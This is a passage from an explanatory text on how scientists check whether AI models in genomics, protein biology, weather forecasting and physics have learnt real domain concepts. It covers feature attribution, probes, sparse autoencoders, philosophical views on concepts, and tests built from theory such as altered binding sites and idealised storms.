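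### From DNA letters to binding proteins

Geneticists face a harder translation, because the inputs to their models are single letters of DNA, which mean little on their own. Biologists think in terms of transcription factors, proteins that attach to short patterns in the DNA, called motifs, and help switch genes on or off. They have catalogued many of these motifs as tables showing how often each of the four letters occurs at each position. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) describes the JASPAR database, which has 2,633 such tables in its core collection.

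In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict which stretches of DNA are open, meaning accessible to proteins, in a given type of cell. One source of data was ATAC-seq, an experiment in which the enzyme Tn5 cuts into open DNA. The network receives a sequence of 2,114 letters and predicts the total number of cuts in the middle 1,000 positions and how those cuts are distributed. In an early version, predicted and measured totals had a correlation of about 0.70 on chromosomes kept out of training.

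They translated the network's behaviour into biological terms in three steps. First, they used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, to score how much each DNA letter contributed to a prediction. The program TF-MoDISco then cut out the high-scoring stretches from 30,000 sequences, aligned them and grouped similar ones into motifs. Finally, they compared these motifs with known ones and with experimental maps of where transcription factors bind. The result is a statement that a biologist can check against the literature, such as "in these cells, the network's predictions depend on the motif of the factor CTCF".

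The motifs behind the predicted totals belonged to well-known transcription factors, but several of those behind the distribution of cuts matched no known factor. They resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut. The network had correctly learnt a pattern in the data, but the pattern came from the experiment, not the cell. Pampari and colleagues therefore trained a small network on closed regions of DNA to learn Tn5's preferences, and checked that it hadn't picked up any transcription-factor motifs. They then trained the main network on what the small one couldn't explain, and the Tn5 motifs disappeared from the results.

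In addition to using attribution scores, they inserted motifs into random DNA sequences and recorded how the predictions changed, which is the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For the factor GATA1, they ran this test on a cell line that produces no GATA factors, so inserting the motif should have had no effect. The uncorrected network still predicted a dip in cutting at the motif, like the one a bound protein leaves, but the dip was identical to the one the enzyme's preferences alone would produce. The corrected network predicted no dip. A biologist who had looked only for familiar motifs could easily have accepted the false dip as a success.

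Across five human cell lines, the corrected networks each relied on 41 to 60 distinct motifs. The motif of HNF4A, for example, appeared only in the liver-derived line, which matches where cells produce that factor. As another check, Pampari and colleagues used a second type of experiment, which uses a different enzyme. They measured how much the cut patterns from the two experiments differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.81 for the raw measurements, 0.58 for the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 for the corrected ones.

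For CTCF, the network's scores for individual motif sites had a correlation above 0.89 with attributions from BPNet, a similar network trained on experiments that measure CTCF binding directly. This agreement gives the scores some support because the two networks learnt from different experiments, but an error common to both networks' attributions could inflate the correlation.

Naming the protein is the least certain step, because related factors often have nearly the same motif and a match may identify only the family. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* reports matches between ChromBPNet's motifs and JASPAR but notes that, for this reason, experiments still have to confirm which factors are involved.

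A missing motif is also hard to interpret. In mouse stem cells, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* found the motif of the factor Nanog with a network trained on binding data but not with one trained on accessibility. Nanog may bind without opening the DNA much, or the accessibility network may have missed the motif. The motifs found also depend on the model. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* identified 23 groups of motifs that a higher-resolution network picked up significantly more often than its predecessor did, but the comparison used sequences chosen because the new network predicted them better.

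The reference knowledge in this field now comes partly from models. JASPAR's 2026 release includes a separate collection of 353 motif patterns for 240 factors, which its curators extracted from 1,259 BPNet networks using DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated these patterns by matching them with existing motif tables, so a network that had learned a new motif could have failed the check. An assessor who compares a new network with this collection is also partly comparing it with other networks already selected for agreeing with the theory. The core collection is a better reference, because curators admit a motif only if they find independent support in the literature.

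## Matching a model's internal features with scientific concepts

Geneticists found ChromBPNet's motifs by scoring its inputs. An assessor can also search a network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes a case) for a concept from the field, such as a binding site or a tropical cyclone. Searching single units usually works poorly because many respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can affect many units at once, an arrangement known as superposition. Assessors therefore mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units.

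### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to tell when a concept is present. The assessor takes cases that people have labelled for the concept, runs them through the network, records the activations $a$ and fits a simple classifier to them:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The network doesn't change. If the probe labels new cases correctly, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily accessible form.

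*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether genome models distinguish the DNA of bacteria from that of phages, the viruses that infect them. For fragments of about 8,000 letters, a probe on the model GENERanno had a Matthews correlation of 0.979, against 0.418 for the same network with random weights. Across the models, more flexible classifiers did only slightly better than linear probes.

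A concept activation vector starts from the same fitted weights, but the assessor uses them to examine the network's output. The weights $w$ point from the cases without the concept towards the cases with it. Scaled to length 1, they give a direction $v$, and the assessor calculates how fast the output $h$ changes along it:

$$S=\nabla h(a)\cdot v.$$

Suppose a layer has two units. The output rises by 3 for each unit of activation in the first and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ = 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so a small step towards the concept raises the output. The usual summary, TCAV, is the share of cases in a class for which $S$ is positive. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reports that TCAV showed that an image classifier associated aprons with women.

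Both methods depend on the labelled examples. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may be a direction for "orange" instead. Neither method can find a concept that the assessor hasn't thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations $x$ of the first as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

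$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is how active it is in the present case. Researchers call these directions features, although they are not inputs to the model. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. For example, if two units often have the activations (2, 2), the autoencoder could reconstruct them from one direction along each unit, with a total activity of 4, or from a single diagonal direction of length 1, with an activity of 2.83. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the diagonal has a smaller activity penalty, so training favours it if the two units often rise together. Researchers hope that the units do so because of a single concept.

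In a common variant, the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features, so it needs no penalty on activity. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this variant to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast the weather from 40 years of records. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at each of 40,962 points on the globe with 512 numbers. The paper's main autoencoder replaced these with 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at each point.

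All this assumes that networks store concepts as directions that can be added together. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions that assumption for weather, because many phenomena have thresholds or depend on shape. A blocking anticyclone, a high-pressure system that stays in place and diverts storms, doesn't become "more blocking" just because the pressure pattern is stronger. The paper's version of the autoencoder learns a separate response curve for each feature, and it used 95.2 per cent of its dictionary when applied to a weather model. That figure doesn't show whether the entries in use mean anything to a meteorologist. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) raises a related difficulty for models of fluid flow, whose features have to capture continuous change instead of discrete concepts.

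### Scoring a match

To compare a feature with a concept, an assessor needs cases labelled for the concept and a threshold above which the feature counts as active. In an invented set of proteins, 200 of 10,000 amino acids lie in zinc fingers, small folds that hold a zinc ion. Precision is the share of active amino acids that lie in zinc fingers. Recall is the share of zinc-finger amino acids on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

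$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

| Activation threshold | Active inside zinc fingers | Active outside | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 180 | 420 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

An assessor who requires an F1 above 0.5 finds a zinc-finger feature only at the middle threshold. The F1 cut-off matters just as much. If the best features for ten concepts score 0.95, 0.88, 0.72, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.12, the assessor can report eight concepts for the same network at a cut-off of 0.3, five at 0.5 or two at 0.8.

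Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, also calculated recall differently. One of their features was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its precision was perfect, but its ordinary recall was 0.011, giving an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised recall and F1 to 1. In the zinc-finger example, if the 60 active amino acids in the bottom row included at least one from every finger, the F1 would rise from 0.46 to 1. The change is reasonable, since a feature can mark a domain without covering it, and features that are active everywhere still have low precision. However, a match under this measure shows only that the feature is a reliable sign of the domain.

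### Proteins, genomes and weather

Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They used a small version with six layers of 320 units and trained autoencoders on its layers, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, choosing the best of five activation thresholds for each feature and concept. A feature counted as matched if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. The best layer had 2,548 matched features, while no layer had more than 46 matched units.

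That contrast overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because it had 32 times as many candidates and several can match the same concept. For example, three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, although the second and third also responded to barrels in other proteins. Counting matched concepts is fairer, and by that measure the features covered up to 143 of the 433 and the units 15. About two thirds of the concepts matched no feature. ESM-2 may not have learnt them, or the autoencoder may have divided them up differently from Swiss-Prot.

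In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar tool, InterProt, and found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. Linear probes fitted to the autoencoder's features recovered sequence patterns that biologists already knew to affect a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell. Family-specific features can be mislabelled, however. If every member of a family has a binding site in the same place, a feature that activates there only in that family will match "binding site" perfectly within the family but miss such sites in other proteins. Testing the feature on unrelated proteins with the same kind of site would expose this. The ontology score in the cancer case had a similar weakness, because it identified proteins and not variants.

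Researchers have since extended this work to larger models and to experimental data. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* applies the method to the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 on which the structure predictor ESMFold is based. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares features with laboratory measurements of what mutations do. Proteins lost more function when a variant reduced the activity of a concept-matched feature at more positions. This is better evidence than another match with annotations, since the researchers didn't use the measurements to find the features. But a harmful variant may disturb ESM-2's activations generally, so the matched features should be compared with features that match no concept. By contrast, *Mechanistic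 interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model already trained on stability measurements, and acknowledges that the model's features are not independent of that training.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features associated with the boundaries of protein-coding segments in genes, transcription factor binding sites, elements of protein structure and prophages, which are phage genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire describes training the autoencoders with the institute and using Simon and Zou's adjusted F1 to compare features with known genome elements. Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features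 at first inspection. That is sensible for exploration, but the published matches therefore don't represent the whole network.

The Evo 2 team searched for features that were more active inside a given kind of annotated region than outside it. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* (November 2026) uses the same kind of search to find features for five families of RNA-binding domains. Such a search always returns a best-matching feature, even if the match is poor, so the match needs testing on new data.

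Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on Evo 2's prophage feature, using 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, its average Matthews correlation was 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680, and the best conventional program reached about 0.79. The feature is therefore useful for detecting prophages, but its performance varies between genomes, and an assessor couldn't have learnt this from a few well-chosen ones.

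The feature is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, and it stays active when researchers scramble the spacers' letters. The Evo 2 team took this to mean that the model associates spacers with phages instead of memorising phage sequences. The feature may simply respond to the place where phage DNA normally sits, even when none is there. Under either interpretation, the name "prophage" is too narrow.

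MacMillan and Ouellette tested GraphCast's features against a dataset in which people had marked tropical cyclones on weather maps. They fitted a logistic probe to one feature at a time, and the best feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. That is a strong result, because points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1. It would still fall short of Simon and Zou's cut-off, so GraphCast would have no cyclone feature by their rule.

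Two other GraphCast features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that followed only the time of year, with the right delay, would track it too. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice for the season could distinguish the two explanations.

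### Whether the network uses the concept

A network can represent a concept without using it. The influenza network that relied on the day of the week also received the number of infections as an input. Its first layer probably passes on both, so a probe there could recover the number of infections almost perfectly, even though the later layers ignore it. *From conservation scores to language models*, an October 2026 review, gives a similar warning about attention weights, which govern how much one amino acid affects a protein model's processing of another. Up to 63 per cent of the high-confidence weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3 per cent expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions.

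A concept activation vector gives some evidence of use, because it concerns the output. But it measures only the effect of a very small step, and the effect of adding or removing the whole concept may be different. The more direct test is to change a feature and let the network carry on. If the assessor changes the activity of feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the layer's activations become

$$x'=x+(f_i'-f_i)\,d_i .$$

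Everything else in $x$ stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Simon and Zou did this with features for glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three places later, a hidden amino acid. When they increased three features associated with the repeating pattern, at the visible glycine only, the predicted probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position. Increasing three features that simply recognise glycine had no such effect. The test is convincing because both sets of features are active on glycine, but only the first set affects the prediction as the pattern requires. However, Simon and Zou chose a very simple pattern because the right answer was easy to measure. Goodfire says that steering Evo 2 in this way is still at an early stage.

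MacMillan and Ouellette tested their cyclone feature on Hurricane Ida, starting the forecast on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. They ran GraphCast forward for ten days in six-hour steps, multiplying the feature's activity at every step by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. At 1.5 the storm grew without limit, but at the other settings it kept roughly to its path and died away over land. For moderate changes, the winds around the eye also stayed in balance with the pressure, as physics requires.

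So GraphCast's forecasts depend on the feature, but it is less certain that the feature represents a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette say that a feature that only detected strong rotation could look like a hurricane detector, and changing it would probably also strengthen or weaken a hurricane. They also leave open whether the physical balance comes from the feature or from later layers that correct a disturbed state. Amplifying a rotation feature in the same storm, and amplifying the cyclone feature in a storm outside the tropics, would help distinguish these possibilities.

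### Features that match nothing

Across all layers combined, fewer than 20 per cent of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2 matched concepts in Swiss-Prot. Some of the rest had no match because the reference knowledge has gaps. For example, one feature responded to a repeating protein shape that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Databases of short functional patterns, or motifs, are even smaller than Swiss-Prot. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one standard collection had about 350 motifs in 2025.

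Missing labels also lower the scores of features that do match. Simon and Zou describe a feature for the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes, that was active on one protein without the label. Another database confirmed that the protein has the motif. Simon and Zou chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such apparent mistakes turn out to be correct. Lindsey and colleagues provide a better estimate for prophages. They reviewed all 305 regions that genome models had flagged but the reference data didn't list. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones, while the other 191 had only a weak phage signal or were probably something else.

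Other unmatched features come from the way engineers built the model. For example, some of GraphCast's features follow the grid it calculates on and often have nothing to do with the weather. A scientist who didn't know the model's architecture could easily mistake such a feature for a discovery.

Simon and Zou also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated them. Given these descriptions and information about other proteins, Claude then predicted how strongly each protein would activate the feature. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and it was about the same whether or not the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many unmatched features are therefore regular enough to describe. But the test used only the highest activation anywhere in a protein, so a description could score well by naming the right protein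 family without identifying what the feature responds to. Adams and colleagues suggest that unmatched features that help to predict a property may reflect unknown mechanisms, though biologists would need to test this.

### Whether the network has the concept

Philosophers disagree about whether a network has a concept even when one of its features is active at the right times and affects the output in the right way. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, but that there is only weak evidence that single units store them. In one well-known study of image classifiers, researchers counted a unit as matching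 an object if the region where it was active overlapped with the object's outline by as little as 4 per cent, and the best examples overlapped by only 30 per cent. Removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average.

These objections don't rule out the directions autoencoders find, because Freiesleben allows a part to be a combination of other parts. The cyclone feature comes close to meeting both conditions, although the strongest reduction MacMillan and Ouellette describe only halved the feature.

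In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that a concept has to connect with other concepts and stay useful when the task changes. The parrot Alex, for example, could say whether two unfamiliar objects had the same colour or the same shape, so it could apply either concept in new combinations. Boge thinks current networks have only functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but not in others.

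Boge's best evidence for proxies comes from an image generator. When researchers disabled units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from its pictures. But other units produced greyish smudges in pictures of bedrooms, which nobody who understood bedrooms would connect with beds. Boge infers that the generator had learnt pixel correlations rather than concepts. That inference seems hasty, because someone can have a good concept of a bed along with a few strange associations. Failure on new tasks would be stronger evidence. Boge predicts such failures for several of the examples but reports no tests of those predictions.

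The physics examples are also less direct than they look. In one study, a network learnt to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. Physicists then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to identify it, and in the simpler of two simulations the network did no better than chance. The network therefore depended on information tied to the mass, but because the physicists changed only the data, the result doesn't show that anything inside the network represented mass. Another network, SciNet, learnt to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum through a bottleneck of three units. One unit tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing. This match is unusually clean, but the designers had left the network little room to represent anything else.

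One objection is that proxies are too easy to come by. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has one for "person", and that a regression model with a term for socio-economic status has one for that. For Boge, the difference is that people put those proxies in by hand, whereas deep networks develop their own. By this standard, the cancer-mutation classifier's ontology score would also be a proxy, but one that people built in.

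Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, sees more evidence than Boge does that networks represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but considers our ability to identify those concepts "severely limited". Simon and Zou's results offer some support, since the features for one kind of protein barrel lay close to those for barrels in general in ESM-2. But closeness alone doesn't show that the network can infer one from the other. Boge also discusses experiments in which people could predict the wrong labels that networks give to distorted images, which suggests that some of these mistakes are less alien than they seem.

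*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) traces part of the confusion to two senses of the word "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or a network. In the relational sense, it is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a town. Finding a pattern of activity in GraphCast therefore doesn't establish that the pattern stands for anything.

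An assessor can use Boge's definition without deciding whether networks have concepts, because it requires stating the tasks in which a feature plays the concept's role. For the cyclone feature, those tasks so far are GraphCast's forecasts of Ida and some other tropical cyclones. Boge's view implies that the feature would fail to play that role in some other tasks, perhaps forecasts of storms stronger than any in the training data.

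## Testing the model on cases where the theory gives the answer

An assessor can test how GraphCast handles storms stronger than any in its training data by constructing such a storm, running the forecast and comparing the result with the prediction from atmospheric physics. This doesn't require looking inside the model, and it works wherever the domain theory gives a definite answer, even for conditions that nobody has observed.

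### Designing a test

To test the hypothetical network that forecasts a hospital's influenza admissions, the assessor starts by choosing a prediction that a network would probably get wrong if it had only fitted a curve to its training data. "Four times as many infections lead to about four times as many admissions" is a good choice, because infections barely changed during the winter that supplied the data. "Admissions fall at weekends" is a poor one, because that pattern appears throughout the records.

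Next, the assessor builds the inputs, for example two Wednesdays that differ only in having 100 and 400 infections, and fixes a tolerance before running the network. Some patients come from outside the town, so a forecast that rises by a factor of three to five might count as a pass. A network that relies only on the day of the week will forecast the same number of admissions for both Wednesdays and fail. A test of a change that should have no effect according to the theory is also useful, because a network whose forecast changes too much with every input could pass the other tests.

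Held-out data, the cases modellers set aside to test a network after training, would not have exposed this fault. They come from the same quiet winter, so a network that ignores infections does well on them too. Several things also tend to change at once in real records, whereas modellers can construct inputs in which only one changes.

### Disturbances in an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such tests on Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model that learnt to forecast from global weather records for 1979 to 2017. They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and disturbed it in one place. Pangu-Weather would change even an undisturbed average atmosphere, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

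$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\bigl[N(\bar x)-\bar x\bigr]+f.$$

Here $N$ is Pangu-Weather, $x_t$ is the atmosphere at step $t$, $\bar x$ is the average atmosphere, and $f$ is any added heating. Without a disturbance or heating, the formula returns $\bar x$ at every step, so any change must come from the disturbance or heating.

In all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu-Weather, a local disturbance spread gradually. They had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training imposed the physical limit on how fast a disturbance can travel. When they warmed the tropics around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day, waves moved out into both hemispheres over 20 days and grew larger in the Northern Hemisphere, where it was winter. A disturbance over the western North Pacific developed into a chain of storms like those seen there in winter, but the storms were much weaker when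 Hakim and Masanam used the summer average.

The hardest test began with an area of low pressure about five kilometres up and no wind, a state that hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. In theory, air should start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it to the right until it circles the low. After one hour, Pangu-Weather predicted air flowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind speed had doubled and the wind had turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. When the researchers put the low on the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

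In the last experiment, the researchers placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in summer. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep didn't intensify, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and when the researchers removed all the humidity and started again with a system that had become a hurricane, it decayed. No day in the training data had a completely dry atmosphere, so Pangu-Weather can't have copied this result from a similar case.

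These results are good evidence that the model responds in the right way, but weaker evidence that it responds by the right amount. Hakim and Masanam didn't run a physics-based model on the same inputs, and they describe the agreement as qualitative. They also didn't set tolerances. They compare the six hours the wind took to turn with the nine hours a Foucault pendulum takes to make a quarter turn at that latitude, but don't say whether three hours or fifteen would have counted as a failure.

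### Small errors and extreme storms

Pangu-Weather fails a different test. In the atmosphere, tiny errors grow quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones, and the smaller the error, the faster it initially grows. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it means that successive improvements in measurement extend a forecast by less and less. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms an earlier finding by Selz and Craig that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. In the physics-based model ICON, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in the AI models, errors of every size grew at the same exponential rate. If that rate doubled errors every day, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by ten days, and doing so again would add another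 ten. A meteorologist who used such a model to plan a network of weather stations could greatly overestimate how much the network would improve forecasts.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. In theory, this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, so small errors grow very rapidly when time is reversed. But one network remained skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast network.

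They trace both failures to training data that leave out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. To test this, they used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that mimics the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, some to run the system forwards and some backwards, on data with different amounts of detail. When the networks were trained on all the detail, errors grew rapidly, much as in the equations, and running the system backwards broke down as it should. But forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than with the least detailed data.

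Pangu-Weather, which has separately trained versions for different time steps, shows the same trade-off. The version with a 24-hour step forecasts skilfully for 9.3 days but has no butterfly effect. The one-hour version, when run continuously, has something like a butterfly effect but is skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this is the real effect, since the one-hour version also produces too much variation at the smallest scales. Still, an assessor who used only this test would prefer the one-hour version, even though it is much worse at forecasting.

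Newer models generate many possible forecasts instead of one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with a physics-based system over five days in June 2021. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learnt components, transferred energy from small scales to large ones as expected. The other three, which contain no physical equations, did not, although they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. The paper also concludes that these models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the spread between forecasts in the three purely learnt models started as large as in the physics-based system, so it had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM started with much less spread, and that spread did not grow as it should have.

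AI weather models also struggle with storms stronger than any in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list the inability to forecast such unprecedented extremes, or "gray swans", among the models' known failures, but add that models can learn from similar events in other regions. A strict test therefore needs a storm unlike any in the training data, from any region. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, offer a way to build one. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model forecast that it would turn towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. An assessor could give the altered starting conditions to another model, but should take the expected answer from a physics-based model that was not used to construct the storm.

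Results on real storms are more favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast position better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. But its peak winds were too weak, whereas those of the physics-based system stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data on average. Stronger winds should go with lower central pressure, and FGN reproduced this relation after the researchers corrected for the overall bias, even though its training scored wind and pressure separately. Rare tracks can be harder to forecast than rare strengths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks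 overall but did worse on sudden turns.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. They do very well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of the ligands in one benchmark within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, and 93.2 per cent when given the binding site's location.

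Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether four co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They used the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site help to hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers tried three different ways of replacing all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

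| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Probability of staying bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All bound |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | All bound, with little change |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0.00 | Two entirely in the site, two shifted but still drawn to it |
| Amino acids with very different properties | 0.00 | All in the original site |

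The models clearly failed on the last two replacements. Some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms. The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than Masters and colleagues suggest, because even in the simulation ATP had a 42 per cent chance of staying bound. The natural complex was also in the models' training data, but three of the four made the same mistake with MEK1, a protein that was not in that data.

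The researchers then repeated the three replacements on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, the model placed 78 per cent of the ligands correctly in the natural proteins, and still put 42 to 52 per cent in the same place after the replacements. The researchers didn't simulate these complexes, so nobody knows exactly how many ligands should have moved.

Another experiment shows why researchers should calculate the expected answer where possible. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to the protein glucose dehydrogenase. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the probability that glucose stayed bound was 0.81 with one methyl group and 0.06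 with two, so Chai-1 moved it too soon. Boltz-1 made the opposite error, keeping the glucose close to the site even with every methyl group added.

Masters and colleagues think the inputs explain much of the failure. Most co-folding models rely on an alignment of related proteins and on known structures of similar ones. A database search will probably return the same alignment and structures for the altered protein as for the natural one, so most of the input doesn't change. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found a related weakness with unaltered proteins, where accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to those in the training data.

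### Orbits and the law of gravitation

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would make the same advance, from predicting orbits to finding the force. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

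Their test, the inductive-bias probe, examines what the network learns from a little new data. In Newton's theory, an orbit's state at any moment consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had learnt Newtonian mechanics, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. The researchers compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. Unlike the oracle, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

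They then trained the network to predict the force itself, which should follow

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and some didn't include the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

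A planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore revealed the force at two points on each test orbit. The oracle still had an easier task than the network, which had to extract the state from a sequence of positions. The oracle's success shows that the answers follow from the state, but not how hard it is to get them from positions.

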